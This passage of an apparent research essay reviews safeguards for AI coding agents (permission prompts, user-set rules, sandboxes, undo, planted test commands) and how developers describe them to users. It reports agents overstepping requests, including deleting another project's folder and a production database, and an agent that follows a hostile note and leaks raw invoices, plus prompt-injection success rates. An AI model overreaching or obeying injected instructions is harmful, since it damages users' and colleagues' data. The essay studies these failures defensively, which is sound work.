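The researchers wrote those limits themselves, but an agent has to get them from the user. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, cite experiments in which asking about gaps in the instructions improved agents' success by up to 74%. Stopping to ask may also restrain agents. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that an agent framework that asks before continuing took far fewer unrequested actions than Claude Code, Codex and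 Gemini, but these products differ in other ways too.

Questions interrupt the user, and people may answer routine questions as carelessly as they approve routine prompts. An agent could interrupt less often by checking first and asking only if it finds something doubtful, such as branches that belong to a colleague. Users might word their requests more loosely if they expected such a question, but this would do little harm as long as the agent always asked.

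Another way to avoid repeated questions is to have users set rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 Americans who didn't work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

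One group approved or refused each action. In the second group, an AI model let eight actions through and left the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones, to the user. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

People who wrote rules stopped only 40% of the overreaching actions, compared with 60% for people who reviewed everything and 54% for people helped by the AI model. The difference between the rule-writers and the people helped by the AI model could be due to chance. The rule-writers chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, which left the decisions for later, and then approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% for people who reviewed everything.

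Perhaps people who had written rules felt they had already dealt with the danger, which would be a form of risk compensation, but Yan's data can't show whether this was the reason. Nothing real was at stake, and some of the overreach was arguably helpful, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight. Still, only 10 of the 35 rule-writers chose a "never" rule on private information, though it would have blocked two overreaching actions and nothing the task required.

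Narrower rules may work better. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents a permission system called ConLeash. When an agent tries to search a file, ConLeash lets the user allow searches of that file only, or of the folder it is in. The choice becomes a rule, and later actions run without a prompt if they stay within it. The system evaluates an action by where it reads data, where it sends the result, how sensitive the data is, and what it changes.

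Sixteen people tried both ConLeash and ordinary prompts, which offered "allow", "deny" or "always allow" for a whole tool. They granted lasting permission in 46% of decisions with ConLeash and 13% with ordinary prompts, but ConLeash's permissions were much narrower. About 42% of actions ran without a prompt because an earlier choice covered them. Fifteen people preferred ConLeash. These results show that people will use narrower permissions, but they don't show that narrower permissions stop more harmful actions.

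The 16 participants were wary of automatic approval. Fourteen said they would use a permission checker like Claude Code's auto mode only for low-stakes tasks, and one wouldn't use it at all. When the researchers described a case in which auto mode classified an action as safe but ConLeash would prompt the user, all 16 preferred ConLeash's decision. One thought it "better to be bothered than have catastrophic consequences". Yet only three said they usually read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "always allow" just to make prompts go away.

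The researchers also replayed 50 real work sessions. ConLeash flagged 278 of the 291 actions that went beyond what the user had previously allowed, while auto mode flagged six. The test measured what ConLeash was built to do, and many of those actions may have been harmless. But in one session, auto mode allowed an agent working on one project to delete a folder in another.

### Fewer prompts and clearer ones

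Showing users fewer approval prompts, by asking only about actions that are irreversible or affect other people, may not be enough to keep them reading carefully. In Yan's experiment, people who saw ten prompts approved 46% of the overreaching actions, slightly more than people who saw 18. Eighteen prompts are probably too few to cause much fatigue, but the result shows that people don't automatically read more carefully when a system asks less often.

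The information in the approval prompt also matters. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals. The agent reads a hostile note, copies the raw invoices into a file, and asks to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The recipient is right and the filename looks harmless, so an ordinary prompt gives the user no reason to refuse.

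The researchers had 80 volunteers judge requests like this, half of which were unsafe. Each person used one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
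| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The final step, which only organised the information better, may have made no difference to unsafe approvals. When the danger depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with or without this final step.

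Better prompts have serious drawbacks if most requests are safe. Suppose 1% of requests are unsafe and people respond as they did in the study. For every 1,000 requests, replacing the short description with the fullest prompt would prevent about three unsafe approvals, but people would refuse about 58 more safe requests and spend nearly five more hours deciding. People would probably be less alert than in the study if unsafe requests were this rare. A detailed prompt therefore makes sense for a command that deletes a colleague's branch, but not for every command.

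To choose which actions need a prompt, the software has to predict what they will do. Zhong and colleagues note that an ordinary command to build a program can run hidden code that reads the user's passwords. Their file system, YoloFS, prompts the user about access to sensitive files instead of judging the wording of commands. It needed fewer user interactions on 112 routine tasks than the usual prompts, and agents succeeded just as often. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should also show whether an action can be undone, with stronger warnings or an extra confirmation if it can't.

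*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a permission checker that runs each command in an isolated environment before deciding whether to allow it. Caper records which files the command changes and whether it tries to use the network, then gives a short report to an AI model. If the model blocks the command, Caper restores the previous state and tells the agent why.

The researchers tested Caper on tasks in which harmless-looking commands ran tools that secretly deleted or overwrote files. With Claude Code's auto mode, 62.7% of these tasks ended in harm. When Caper replaced auto mode's checker, the rate fell to 6.9%. Caper blocked only 2% of matching harmless commands. In another version of the test, the model without the report blocked 62% of the harmless commands, so the report did more than make the model stricter.

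Caper improves the safeguard rather than the user's behaviour, and it can't add a limit the user left out. A tool could also behave differently when it runs again outside the test environment.

Users could instead review a whole plan before the agent starts. They reject plans in Claude Code far more often than individual actions, but that doesn't show whether they notice danger. Reviewing a plan also can't catch problems that arise later. In the invoice example, the user could have read and approved a good plan before the agent saw the hostile note.

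### Limits that hold whatever the user asks

Vague instructions don't weaken a sandbox the way they weaken a permission checker. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a sandbox for Claude Code in which commands can change files only in the current folder and reach only approved websites. The operating system enforces both limits, including on any programs that the commands start. Anthropic found that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use, but this figure doesn't measure how much harm it prevents.

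The web version of Claude Code limits access further. The agent works without the user's passwords, and a separate program checks that the agent sends changes only to the branch set for the task. This should prevent even a carelessly worded request to "clean up old branches" from deleting a colleague's branch on the shared server.

If programmers pay less attention when an agent works in a sandbox, they risk little from damage the sandbox would block, but more from damage inside it. Zhong and colleagues found that 42% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks they studied involved harm outside the project folder. A sandbox that protected everything outside that folder would therefore still allow more than half of such cases.

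A sandbox also fails if its limits are too wide. Wang and colleagues trace the loss of a production database in July 2025 to a sandbox that let Replit's agent change live data during development work. They add that "always allow" choices keep widening an agent's access and nothing narrows it again. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic prefers fixed limits to relying only on prompts or the model's judgement. It also reports that Anthropic has had to redesign some of those limits after failures, including failures along network routes it had deliberately left open.

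Users can also switch off a sandbox that gets in their way. Anthropic's documentation explains how an organisation can enforce a particular kind of isolation for its staff. This protects colleagues from a user who wants to save time by putting them at risk, but the organisation then needs a quick way to grant exceptions.

Users can set firm limits for themselves too. ConLeash lets them write a rule, such as never sending outsiders any file stored outside the project folder, and enforces it regardless of any permission they grant later. A rule that a user writes while thinking about safety will still apply when they are in a hurry.

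The software turned 45 of the participants' 48 rules into working blocks, but it couldn't interpret some vague ones, such as "don't touch my photos". In simulated sessions where an agent broke a rule, the software made every decision correctly in 86% of sessions using one service and 74% of sessions using several. Firm rules can also block useful work. In Yan's experiment, "never" rules stopped 31 overreaching actions, but also 11 that the task required.

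### Undo and careless users

Interface designers have long argued for undo instead of warnings. The web-design magazine A List Apart advised designers never to use a warning when they mean undo. InformIT's *Bad UI of the Week* similarly argues that people soon learn to click through confirmation boxes, while undo gives them longer to notice a mistake. Undo is also one of the few protections that still help after the user, the agent and the checker have all missed a problem.

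YoloFS holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes.

Dix, Mancini and Levialdi (1996) argued in *Alas I am Undone* that undo encourages risky behaviour. People who expect to be able to reverse their mistakes will make more of them, including some they can't reverse.

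Experiments on planning give this some support. In *Planning and the user interface*, O'Hara and Payne (1999) predicted that people would plan more if each step took more time or effort. According to *The role of interface style in planning*, they found that people planned more when errors were harder to recover from. In *A Study of User Behavior in Problemsolving with an Interactive Computer*, Seven, Boehm and Watson (1971) had 20 people solve a planning problem on a computer. Those who had to wait five minutes between attempts did better work in less time than those who could try again immediately, but an eight-minute wait was disruptive.

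These studies suggest that people think less when trying again takes little effort. They don't show that people do more lasting harm, since trial and error can work well when mistakes really are reversible.

Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, apply the argument to AI agents but worry mainly about developers. If an agent can easily reverse its mistakes, a developer may let it guess what the user wants more often instead of stopping to ask. The developer gets a smoother product, but the failures harm other people. Bhatia and Neuman still want better recovery from mistakes, but they would count every reversal against the agent's record, as airlines record near misses. They call the effect a hypothesis and say nobody has measured it in such systems.

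The reports that Zhong and colleagues collected allow a rough estimate of how strong risk compensation would have to be to outweigh the benefit of an undo feature. Where the outcome was known, 40% of incidents and attacks caused losses that nobody could fully recover. Leaked secrets accounted for about 17 percentage points of that 40%, and overwritten or deleted files for the rest. If undo could restore every file but never reverse a leak, permanent losses would fall from about 40 to 17 per 100 incidents, so incidents would have to become about 2.4 times as common to cancel the benefit. This assumes that people notice the damage in time, and public reports may not be typical of all incidents.

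Undo is much less useful when the agent has to notice the damage. In their test with harmful tools, Wu and colleagues gave agents YoloFS but left them to reverse the changes themselves. The agents reversed something in 66 of 102 tasks, but 35% of the tasks still ended in harm, compared with 8% for Caper. In a broader set of tasks, YoloFS left about as much harm as having no approval at all, partly because an agent can't take back a password it has already sent.

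The objection that undo makes users careless seems weaker for files than for emails, public posts and passwords, where users may expect to undo things they can't. Software could save files automatically and ask for confirmation only before actions the user can't take back. Yan suggests a short countdown before reversible actions, during which the user can cancel. This might avoid many prompts, but people could learn to ignore the countdown too.

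### Planted errors and bonuses

Airports use planted threats to keep baggage screeners alert. Software adds an image of a weapon to an X-ray of an ordinary bag, then tells the screener whether they spotted it. A coding agent could do the same by occasionally showing a harmless approval prompt that contains a dangerous-looking command, and telling users who approve it that it was a test.

Planted commands would give users practice at spotting dangerous ones, which are normally rare. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, adding one planted command for every 100 real ones would raise the rate users see to about eleven in 1,000. Users would also learn immediately when they missed a planted command, and feedback seemed to help the programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues.

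Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers also used planted commands, but to measure attention rather than improve it. In real use, planted commands would add interruptions, and users might dismiss a genuine danger as another test. It would be safer to plant them only among prompts users already have to answer.

Money can also make people rely less on a machine. In the *When Thinking Pays Off* experiment, 180 people had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, they could accept an AI system's answer or work it out themselves. One group earned 6p for every correct answer. The other two earned 3p, plus a bonus for correct answers they worked out themselves. One of these groups could earn a 3p bonus on every image, while the other could earn a 6p bonus only on images where the AI was unsure.

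| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people tend to do better than the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses made people much less likely to accept the AI's answer, but people also gamed them. When every image carried a bonus, people often chose to work out the answer themselves and then gave the same one as the AI. The targeted bonus seemed to improve accuracy, especially where people had an advantage, but the evidence is weak. The paper reports the gains as statistically significant, but with groups of 60, differences this small relative to the variation between people would normally be well within what chance could produce.

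The targeted bonus also slowed people down. Multiplying accuracy by the number of images gives about 15.4 correct answers per person, compared with 16.3 without a bonus. An employer would accept fewer correct answers in exchange for higher accuracy only if mistakes did serious harm. Mistakes at permission prompts can do such harm, since deleting a colleague's work can be far worse than spending a few seconds checking.

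Planted errors could make such bonuses cheaper. In the earlier example, an employer with a very reliable AI had to offer $100 per error-free task to justify $1 worth of checking. If the employer instead planted an error in one task in 20 and paid $20 for each one the worker caught, checking would earn the worker an average of $1 per task, however reliable the AI became. The employer would also have to penalise false alarms, or workers could report every task.

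### Penalties for repeated dangerous requests

Someone who loses nothing when the system refuses a request can keep trying until one succeeds. A warning, a delay or a temporary account limit would give them a reason to stop, and could make a careless user think before resending the same vague request. If Evans is right that fines slow drivers more than the risk of death does, a small, immediate penalty could work better than a distant danger.

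However, penalties based on blocked requests would often punish the wrong people. Suppose 10 of 1,000 actions are dangerous, and a checker blocks 89% of those and 1% of the safe ones. It would block about nine dangerous actions and ten safe ones, so more than half of the blocks would be mistakes. The problem is worse when requests are ambiguous. For these, Yang and colleagues found that Claude Code's checker blocked authorized actions nearly as often as out-of-scope ones. An account limit based on those blocks would hardly distinguish careless users from careful ones.

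A block can also cause harm. Bhatia and Neuman imagine someone whose AI agent pays a deposit on a flat and then sends the application to a letting agency. The agency's software demands a full bank history and biometric identification, so a security system correctly stops the process, but the user loses the deposit. A person could have negotiated or decided to share the information. They suggest that when stopping a process would make the user permanently lose something, the system should first explain the choice and let the user decide.

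Penalties should be mild while the evidence is weak. Claude Code's auto mode already works somewhat like this, since repeated blocks bring back the permission prompts but don't lock the user out. Asking the user to name the exact target before trying again would help a careless person fix the request, with little inconvenience to someone blocked by mistake. Account limits make more sense for repeated attempts to do something clearly harmful, and only after a person has reviewed the attempts. Harsh penalties for ordinary mistakes could lead people to turn the safeguard off or switch to a tool without one.

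### The evidence for each design

| Design | Failure it addresses | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for missing limits | Vague instructions that mislead both the agent and the checker | Strong that clear limits help; weaker that agents' questions obtain them |
| Permission rules set by users | Repeated prompts and overly broad permissions | Mixed: broad categories gave less protection; 16 people liked narrower rules |
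| Prompts that show effects | Commands that look harmless | Moderate: fewer unsafe approvals among 80 volunteers, but half the requests were unsafe |
| Checkers that observe effects | Damage hidden inside ordinary commands | Strong in simulated tasks; untested against changes in users' behaviour |
| Review of whole plans | Approving individual steps by habit | Weak: users reject more plans, but perhaps not the dangerous ones |
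| Sandboxes, narrow access and firm blocks | Damage outside the task, however careless the request | Strong that limits work regardless of wording; real systems have had gaps, and some users disable them |
| Undo | Mistakes that nobody stopped | Moderate for files and weak for leaks; nobody has measured whether it makes users of agents careless |
| Planted errors | Inattention to rare dangers | Indirect: feedback seemed to help programmers |
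| Targeted bonuses | Checking that isn't worth the effort | Strong that people rely less on AI; weak that accuracy improves |
| Penalties for repeated requests | Users who lose nothing by trying again | Weak: mainly an argument from deterrence, with a high risk of punishing careful users |

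## How safeguards should be described to users

How often users expect a safeguard to catch dangerous requests depends partly on what the developer says about it, including its name. The best evidence on this concerns cars that steer and control their own speed but still need an attentive driver. Carmakers have sold such systems under very different names.

*What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a 2018 telephone survey of 2,005 drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Each driver heard the names of two driving systems, chosen at random from Autopilot, Traffic Jam Assist, Super Cruise, Driving Assistant Plus and ProPilot Assist, with no brand or description. Interviewers asked which activities would be safe while the system was running. According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48% thought they could safely take their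 hands off the wheel with Autopilot, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. For napping, the figures were 6% and 3%.

People were most likely to think each activity was safe with Autopilot. Some may have been thinking of news about Tesla, which makes Autopilot, and the survey recorded opinions, not driving. But the names clearly didn't help people tell the systems apart. Super Cruise was the only system that didn't warn drivers for taking their hands off the wheel, because it used a camera to check that they were watching the road, but at most a third of people thought driving hands-free was safe with it.

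### One system with two names

Singer and Jenness (2020), in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, tested two descriptions of Cadillac's Super Cruise on 90 drivers. They ran the experiment for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity. Some drivers learned about the system as "DriveAssist", from materials that emphasised its limits and the driver's responsibility. The others learned about it as "AutonoDrive", from materials that emphasised what it could do. Neither set of materials contained anything false or left out important safety information. Each driver then used the system in the same Cadillac for about 31 miles of motorway.

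All but two of the 90 participants knew that they had to watch the road and be ready to take over at any time. But before the drive, the AutonoDrive group was more confident than the DriveAssist group that the system would prevent a crash in each of the eight dangerous situations the researchers described. After the drive, 84% of the DriveAssist group knew that the system couldn't respond to vehicles beside the car, compared with 44% of the AutonoDrive group. People can therefore know that they must supervise a system and still overestimate which dangers it can handle.

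The description also affected what drivers did. In the first stretch the researchers analysed, the AutonoDrive group had their hands off the wheel 81% of the time and the DriveAssist group 61%. Over the whole drive, the figures were 88% and 77%. Super Cruise allows hands-free driving, so this behaviour shows confidence rather than a mistake. The two groups drove at about the same speed, though a researcher sat beside them and asked anyone who exceeded 70 miles per hour to slow down.

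A better test was when the system handed back control without notice. In the AutonoDrive group, 23% took more than five seconds to take the wheel, compared with 6% in the DriveAssist group. But only about eleven people in total were that slow. At the four-second limit the researchers had chosen in advance, the difference between the groups could easily have been due to chance.

The name was only one of the differences. The AutonoDrive brochure showed a smiling driver with her hands behind her head, and the video's narrator read the limitations quickly in a flat voice. In the live demonstrations, the researcher personally vouched for AutonoDrive. The experiment can't separate the effects of these differences, but it shows that a description can mislead people even when every statement in it is true.

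Driving the car narrowed the gap between the groups, but mostly because the DriveAssist group became more confident too. Before the drive, 27% of them wrongly thought the system would slow down for a tight curve if they had set the speed too high; afterwards, 62% did. The AutonoDrive group became more confident that the system could handle heavy snow, although they had driven it in Maryland between August and October, when heavy snow is unlikely. Users of a coding agent could similarly come to trust a checker to catch dangers they have never seen it handle.

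Overconfidence matters most in an emergency. Singer and Jenness describe a German simulator study by Körber, Baseler and Bengler, who gave people introductory materials that either promoted or lowered trust in a more advanced driving system. People who read the trust-promoting materials looked away from the road more, took longer to respond when the system handed over control in a dangerous situation, and were more likely to crash.

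### California's case against Tesla

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) took Tesla to an administrative court over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and a sentence on Tesla's website about trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". According to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the judge concluded that the names were misleading and broke state law, and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. In December 2025 the DMV accepted the findings but reduced the penalty. It permanently put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension took effect.

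Tesla kept both licences after it stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing, a change that California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) announced on 17 February. It had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". But Tesla also sued to overturn the decision. In a complaint dated 13 February, it said the DMV had "wrongfully and baselessly" called it a false advertiser, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*. In October, The News International's *Tesla renames 'full self-driving' to 'assisted driving' in Europe* (2026) reported that Tesla was using the milder name in several European markets while it sought approval there.

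Customers have had less success so far. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that on 16 October a federal appeals court stopped thousands of Californian buyers from suing Tesla together. They say Tesla misled them about whether its cars had the hardware for full self-driving. The judges found that the buyers couldn't show that all of them had seen the statement. They didn't decide whether the buyers' claim was true, and the lawsuit continues, but not as a class action.

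Neither case measured whether Tesla's wording made anyone drive less carefully. The appeals court asked who had seen what, and that question applies to AI safeguards too. One user reads the announcement, another reads the manual, and a third hears from a colleague that auto mode blocks anything dangerous. Even a careful caveat in the manual corrects the beliefs of only those who read it.

### Warnings that AI can make mistakes

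A warning can make people more doubtful without making them check. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of experiments on AI errors, therefore separates scepticism, verification and reliance on the answer. In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), for example, beginners who made charts with ChatGPT rarely verified them, even though one beginner said it could "always get small things wrong, or pretty big things wrong". The charts had an average of 2.4 design flaws each, and some beginners might not have recognised the flaws if they had looked.

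Most people didn't notice the standing disclaimer in *Are You Sure?*, but getting them to notice may not be enough. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), people discussed a policy with a chatbot. Some saw a label saying that the chatbot was AI, and others saw a disclosure that it was trying to persuade them. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label remembered it (97.8%), though about 30% of the people who saw no label also remembered seeing one. The label gave people almost no new information, since 98% of those who didn't see one also knew they were talking to an AI.

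Fewer people remembered the disclosure about persuasion (79.1%), but it made the chatbot less persuasive. The experiment was about opinions, so it doesn't show that a specific warning would make users check an agent's commands. It does suggest that a warning has to give people new information to work. Most users have heard that AI can make mistakes, but few probably know that a permission checker often can't tell their files from a colleague's.

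People also seem to direct their checking at failures they know about. In *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), users described checking as a routine and most often mentioned mistakes in mathematics and invented references. One user always rechecked calculations because chatbots had got them wrong before. Only 8.5% said they rarely verified anything, but the chart-makers checked very little, so people may report more checking than they do. Still, if experience with invented references leads people to check references, telling users where a permission checker is weak might lead them to check those areas.

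Lowering users' trust in everything an AI does would be a mistake. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that people who trusted a chatbot more did better on questions it answered correctly and worse on questions it answered wrongly. The study didn't assign people to different levels of trust, so other differences between participants may explain part of this result. A general warning that made users less trusting would presumably prevent some errors and cause others.

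A checker could avoid this problem by flagging the cases where its result is uncertain. For example, it might allow a command but note that it couldn't determine who owned the files. Users would then know where to look, provided the checker detected the uncertainty. If it didn't, the implied truth effect could make things worse, because users would take the absence of a note to mean that the result was certain.

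### How developers describe automatic approval

When users are told how accurate a safeguard is, they can take that number as the share of their dangerous requests it will catch. Whether this helps depends on whether the number applies to their own requests. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August 2026, it said it had tested whether the checker was "as safe or safer than an average user clicking through prompts" and reported that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure.

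The comparison with an average user means little unless the reader knows how many dangerous commands an average user catches. A reader who assumes the answer is 80% will conclude that auto mode catches at least 80%. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught 13.6%, so a checker could match them and still miss most dangerous commands. The announcement gives both that figure and the checker's 89%. But the 89% applies to clearly dangerous commands, and a careful reviewer still can't tell whether auto mode is as safe as they are.

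The announcement's final paragraph says that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The advice is good but comes at the end of a long article, and the paragraph attributes the remaining risk to the checker being a classification system. Anthropic's launch warning about ambiguous requests was more useful because it told users about something they could change. The launch announcement also recommended using auto mode in isolated environments.

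In October, Anthropic updated its August announcement to say that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps. The update told users that an automated check would review actions and that "safe actions go ahead, and risky ones are blocked". Taken literally, this means the check catches 100% of risky actions. The launch announcement had said that actions go ahead if the checker *deems* them safe, which at least allows for errors. The October wording also reaches people who may never have used a coding agent and are unlikely to read the test results below it.

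Users can also mistake a statement of a safeguard's purpose for a result. The August announcement says the checker is "designed to never approve" a category of actions that includes sending private code or secrets to outsiders. In Anthropic's tests at launch, the checker let through 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, though the rate may now be lower because Anthropic has since strengthened these rules. "Designed to" describes an aim, as it did on Tesla's website, and users need to know how often the checker achieves it.

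The launch tests also show that a miss rate is partly a developer's choice. On 52 real cases of overreach, the checker's fast first stage missed 6.6%. The full checker missed 17%, but it reduced false blocks on 10,000 ordinary actions from 8.5% to 0.4%. Most users would probably accept the extra misses to avoid the interruptions. Someone who works on a company's production database might not, and they can't decide without knowing about the trade-off.

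OpenAI's Codex has a mode equivalent to Anthropic's auto mode, called Auto-review. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare the two products on 72 attacks that hid instructions in material the agent read, each repeated ten times. No attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's model with Auto-review. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

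Nearly all the credit for stopping every attack in auto mode belongs to the Claude models themselves, because the same kinds of attack succeeded against them only 0.09% of the time on average with no permission checks. Against OpenAI's model, Auto-review cut the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%, a drop of about 69%. Auto-review therefore made much more difference in this test, although Claude Code was safer overall. Neither result covers vague requests from the user.

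Researchers should test the names with a survey like the IIHS one. "Auto-review" suggests that something examines each action, whereas "auto mode" suggests only that the agent works automatically. The survey could give people only a feature's name and ask what they would stop checking themselves.

A checker that would otherwise reduce harm can increase it if the published catch rate is higher than the rate for the user's own requests. Suppose a user believes that the checker catches 89% of dangerous actions, but writes vague requests for which it catches 46%. In the illustrative model of careless requests, with a response strength of 0.5, harm would be about 63% higher than with no checker. If the user knew that the rate was 46%, harm with the same checker would be about 27% lower than with no checker.

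### Whether developers should say less

A safeguard nobody knows about causes no risk compensation, so a developer might do best to say as little as possible about its safeguards. The driving experiments give this view some support. Even the drivers who read cautious materials became overconfident after half an hour on the road. Singer and Jenness also describe a study by Beggiato and colleagues (2015), in which 15 people drove with adaptive cruise control ten times over two months. The drivers tended to forget limitations they had learned about in training but had not experienced.

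If a developer announces a checker and lists its weaknesses, users may remember the checker but forget the weaknesses. Not announcing the checker would avoid this. For example, an agent could keep asking for permission before irreversible actions while a checker silently reviewed the same actions. Users would have no new reason to stop reading the permission requests, and the checker would catch some of what they missed.

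A developer can't easily hide a checker that replaces permission prompts, and users who have heard nothing about it will guess how much it catches. After weeks without visible trouble, they are likely to guess too high.

Hiding a permission checker from users can also make it less effective. The checker misses far fewer out-of-scope actions when the user states the limits of the task, and users who don't know that it reads their instructions have one less reason to state those limits. They also can't know which work is still theirs, such as reviewing the edits inside the project folder that Claude Code's checker skips.

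Leaving out a safeguard's limits may also reduce users' trust in it. In an earlier study by Beggiato and Krems, 51 people read one of three descriptions of adaptive cruise control and then used it three times in a simulator over six weeks. Trust rose among those who had read an accurate description. Those whose description left out the problems lost trust over time and ended up trusting the system least. Lower trust could make people more careful, but it could also lead them to switch off a safeguard that would have helped.

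Each argument fits a different kind of safeguard. A filter that checks a chatbot's answers for instructions on building weapons doesn't replace anything ordinary users do or require anything from them, so a developer loses little by not advertising it, provided anyone who wants to know can find out it exists. A permission checker reviews commands in the user's place and depends on the user's wording, so its users need to know about it. The developer can still keep secret any details that would mainly help attackers.

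### Rewriting "dangerous actions are blocked"

A user who reads "dangerous actions are blocked" learns nothing about what they still have to do. For Claude Code, a more useful version might be:

> A second AI model checks most commands, and changes outside your project folder, before they run. It doesn't check most edits inside the folder. It often misses actions that go beyond a vague request, and in one test it let through more than half of them. It helps to say whose files, which branches and which environment you mean, and what the agent must leave alone. If the agent deletes the wrong thing, you or your colleagues could lose the work for good, so it's best to review changes to live systems yourself.

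This version leaves out the 89%, although the figure is accurate, because readers might remember it and forget the rest. Drivers in the AAA experiment received the same basic facts but formed different beliefs depending on what was emphasized. A developer that wants to publish the 89% could put it on a page of test results, next to the rate for vague requests, but would have to update both figures whenever the checker changed.

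Most people won't read even a paragraph of this length, and those who do may forget the limits they never run into. The software could instead repeat the relevant part when it matters. After a request to "clean up old branches", for instance, it could display "The checker can't determine whose branches you mean. Name them, or say 'only mine'." This message would appear only when a request is vague, so users would have less reason to ignore it than a permanent notice.

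The developer should test the wording before using it. Asking people whether the checker can make mistakes would be almost useless, since 88 of the 90 drivers knew the equivalent rule and many still overrated the system. A better test would show different descriptions to different users and ask each to estimate how many of a hundred wrong deletions the checker would stop if they worded the request as they normally do. Researchers could then give everyone the same clean-up task and count how many specify whose files the agent may delete. If the new description makes the estimates more accurate but the instructions stay just as vague, it has corrected users' beliefs without making them more careful.
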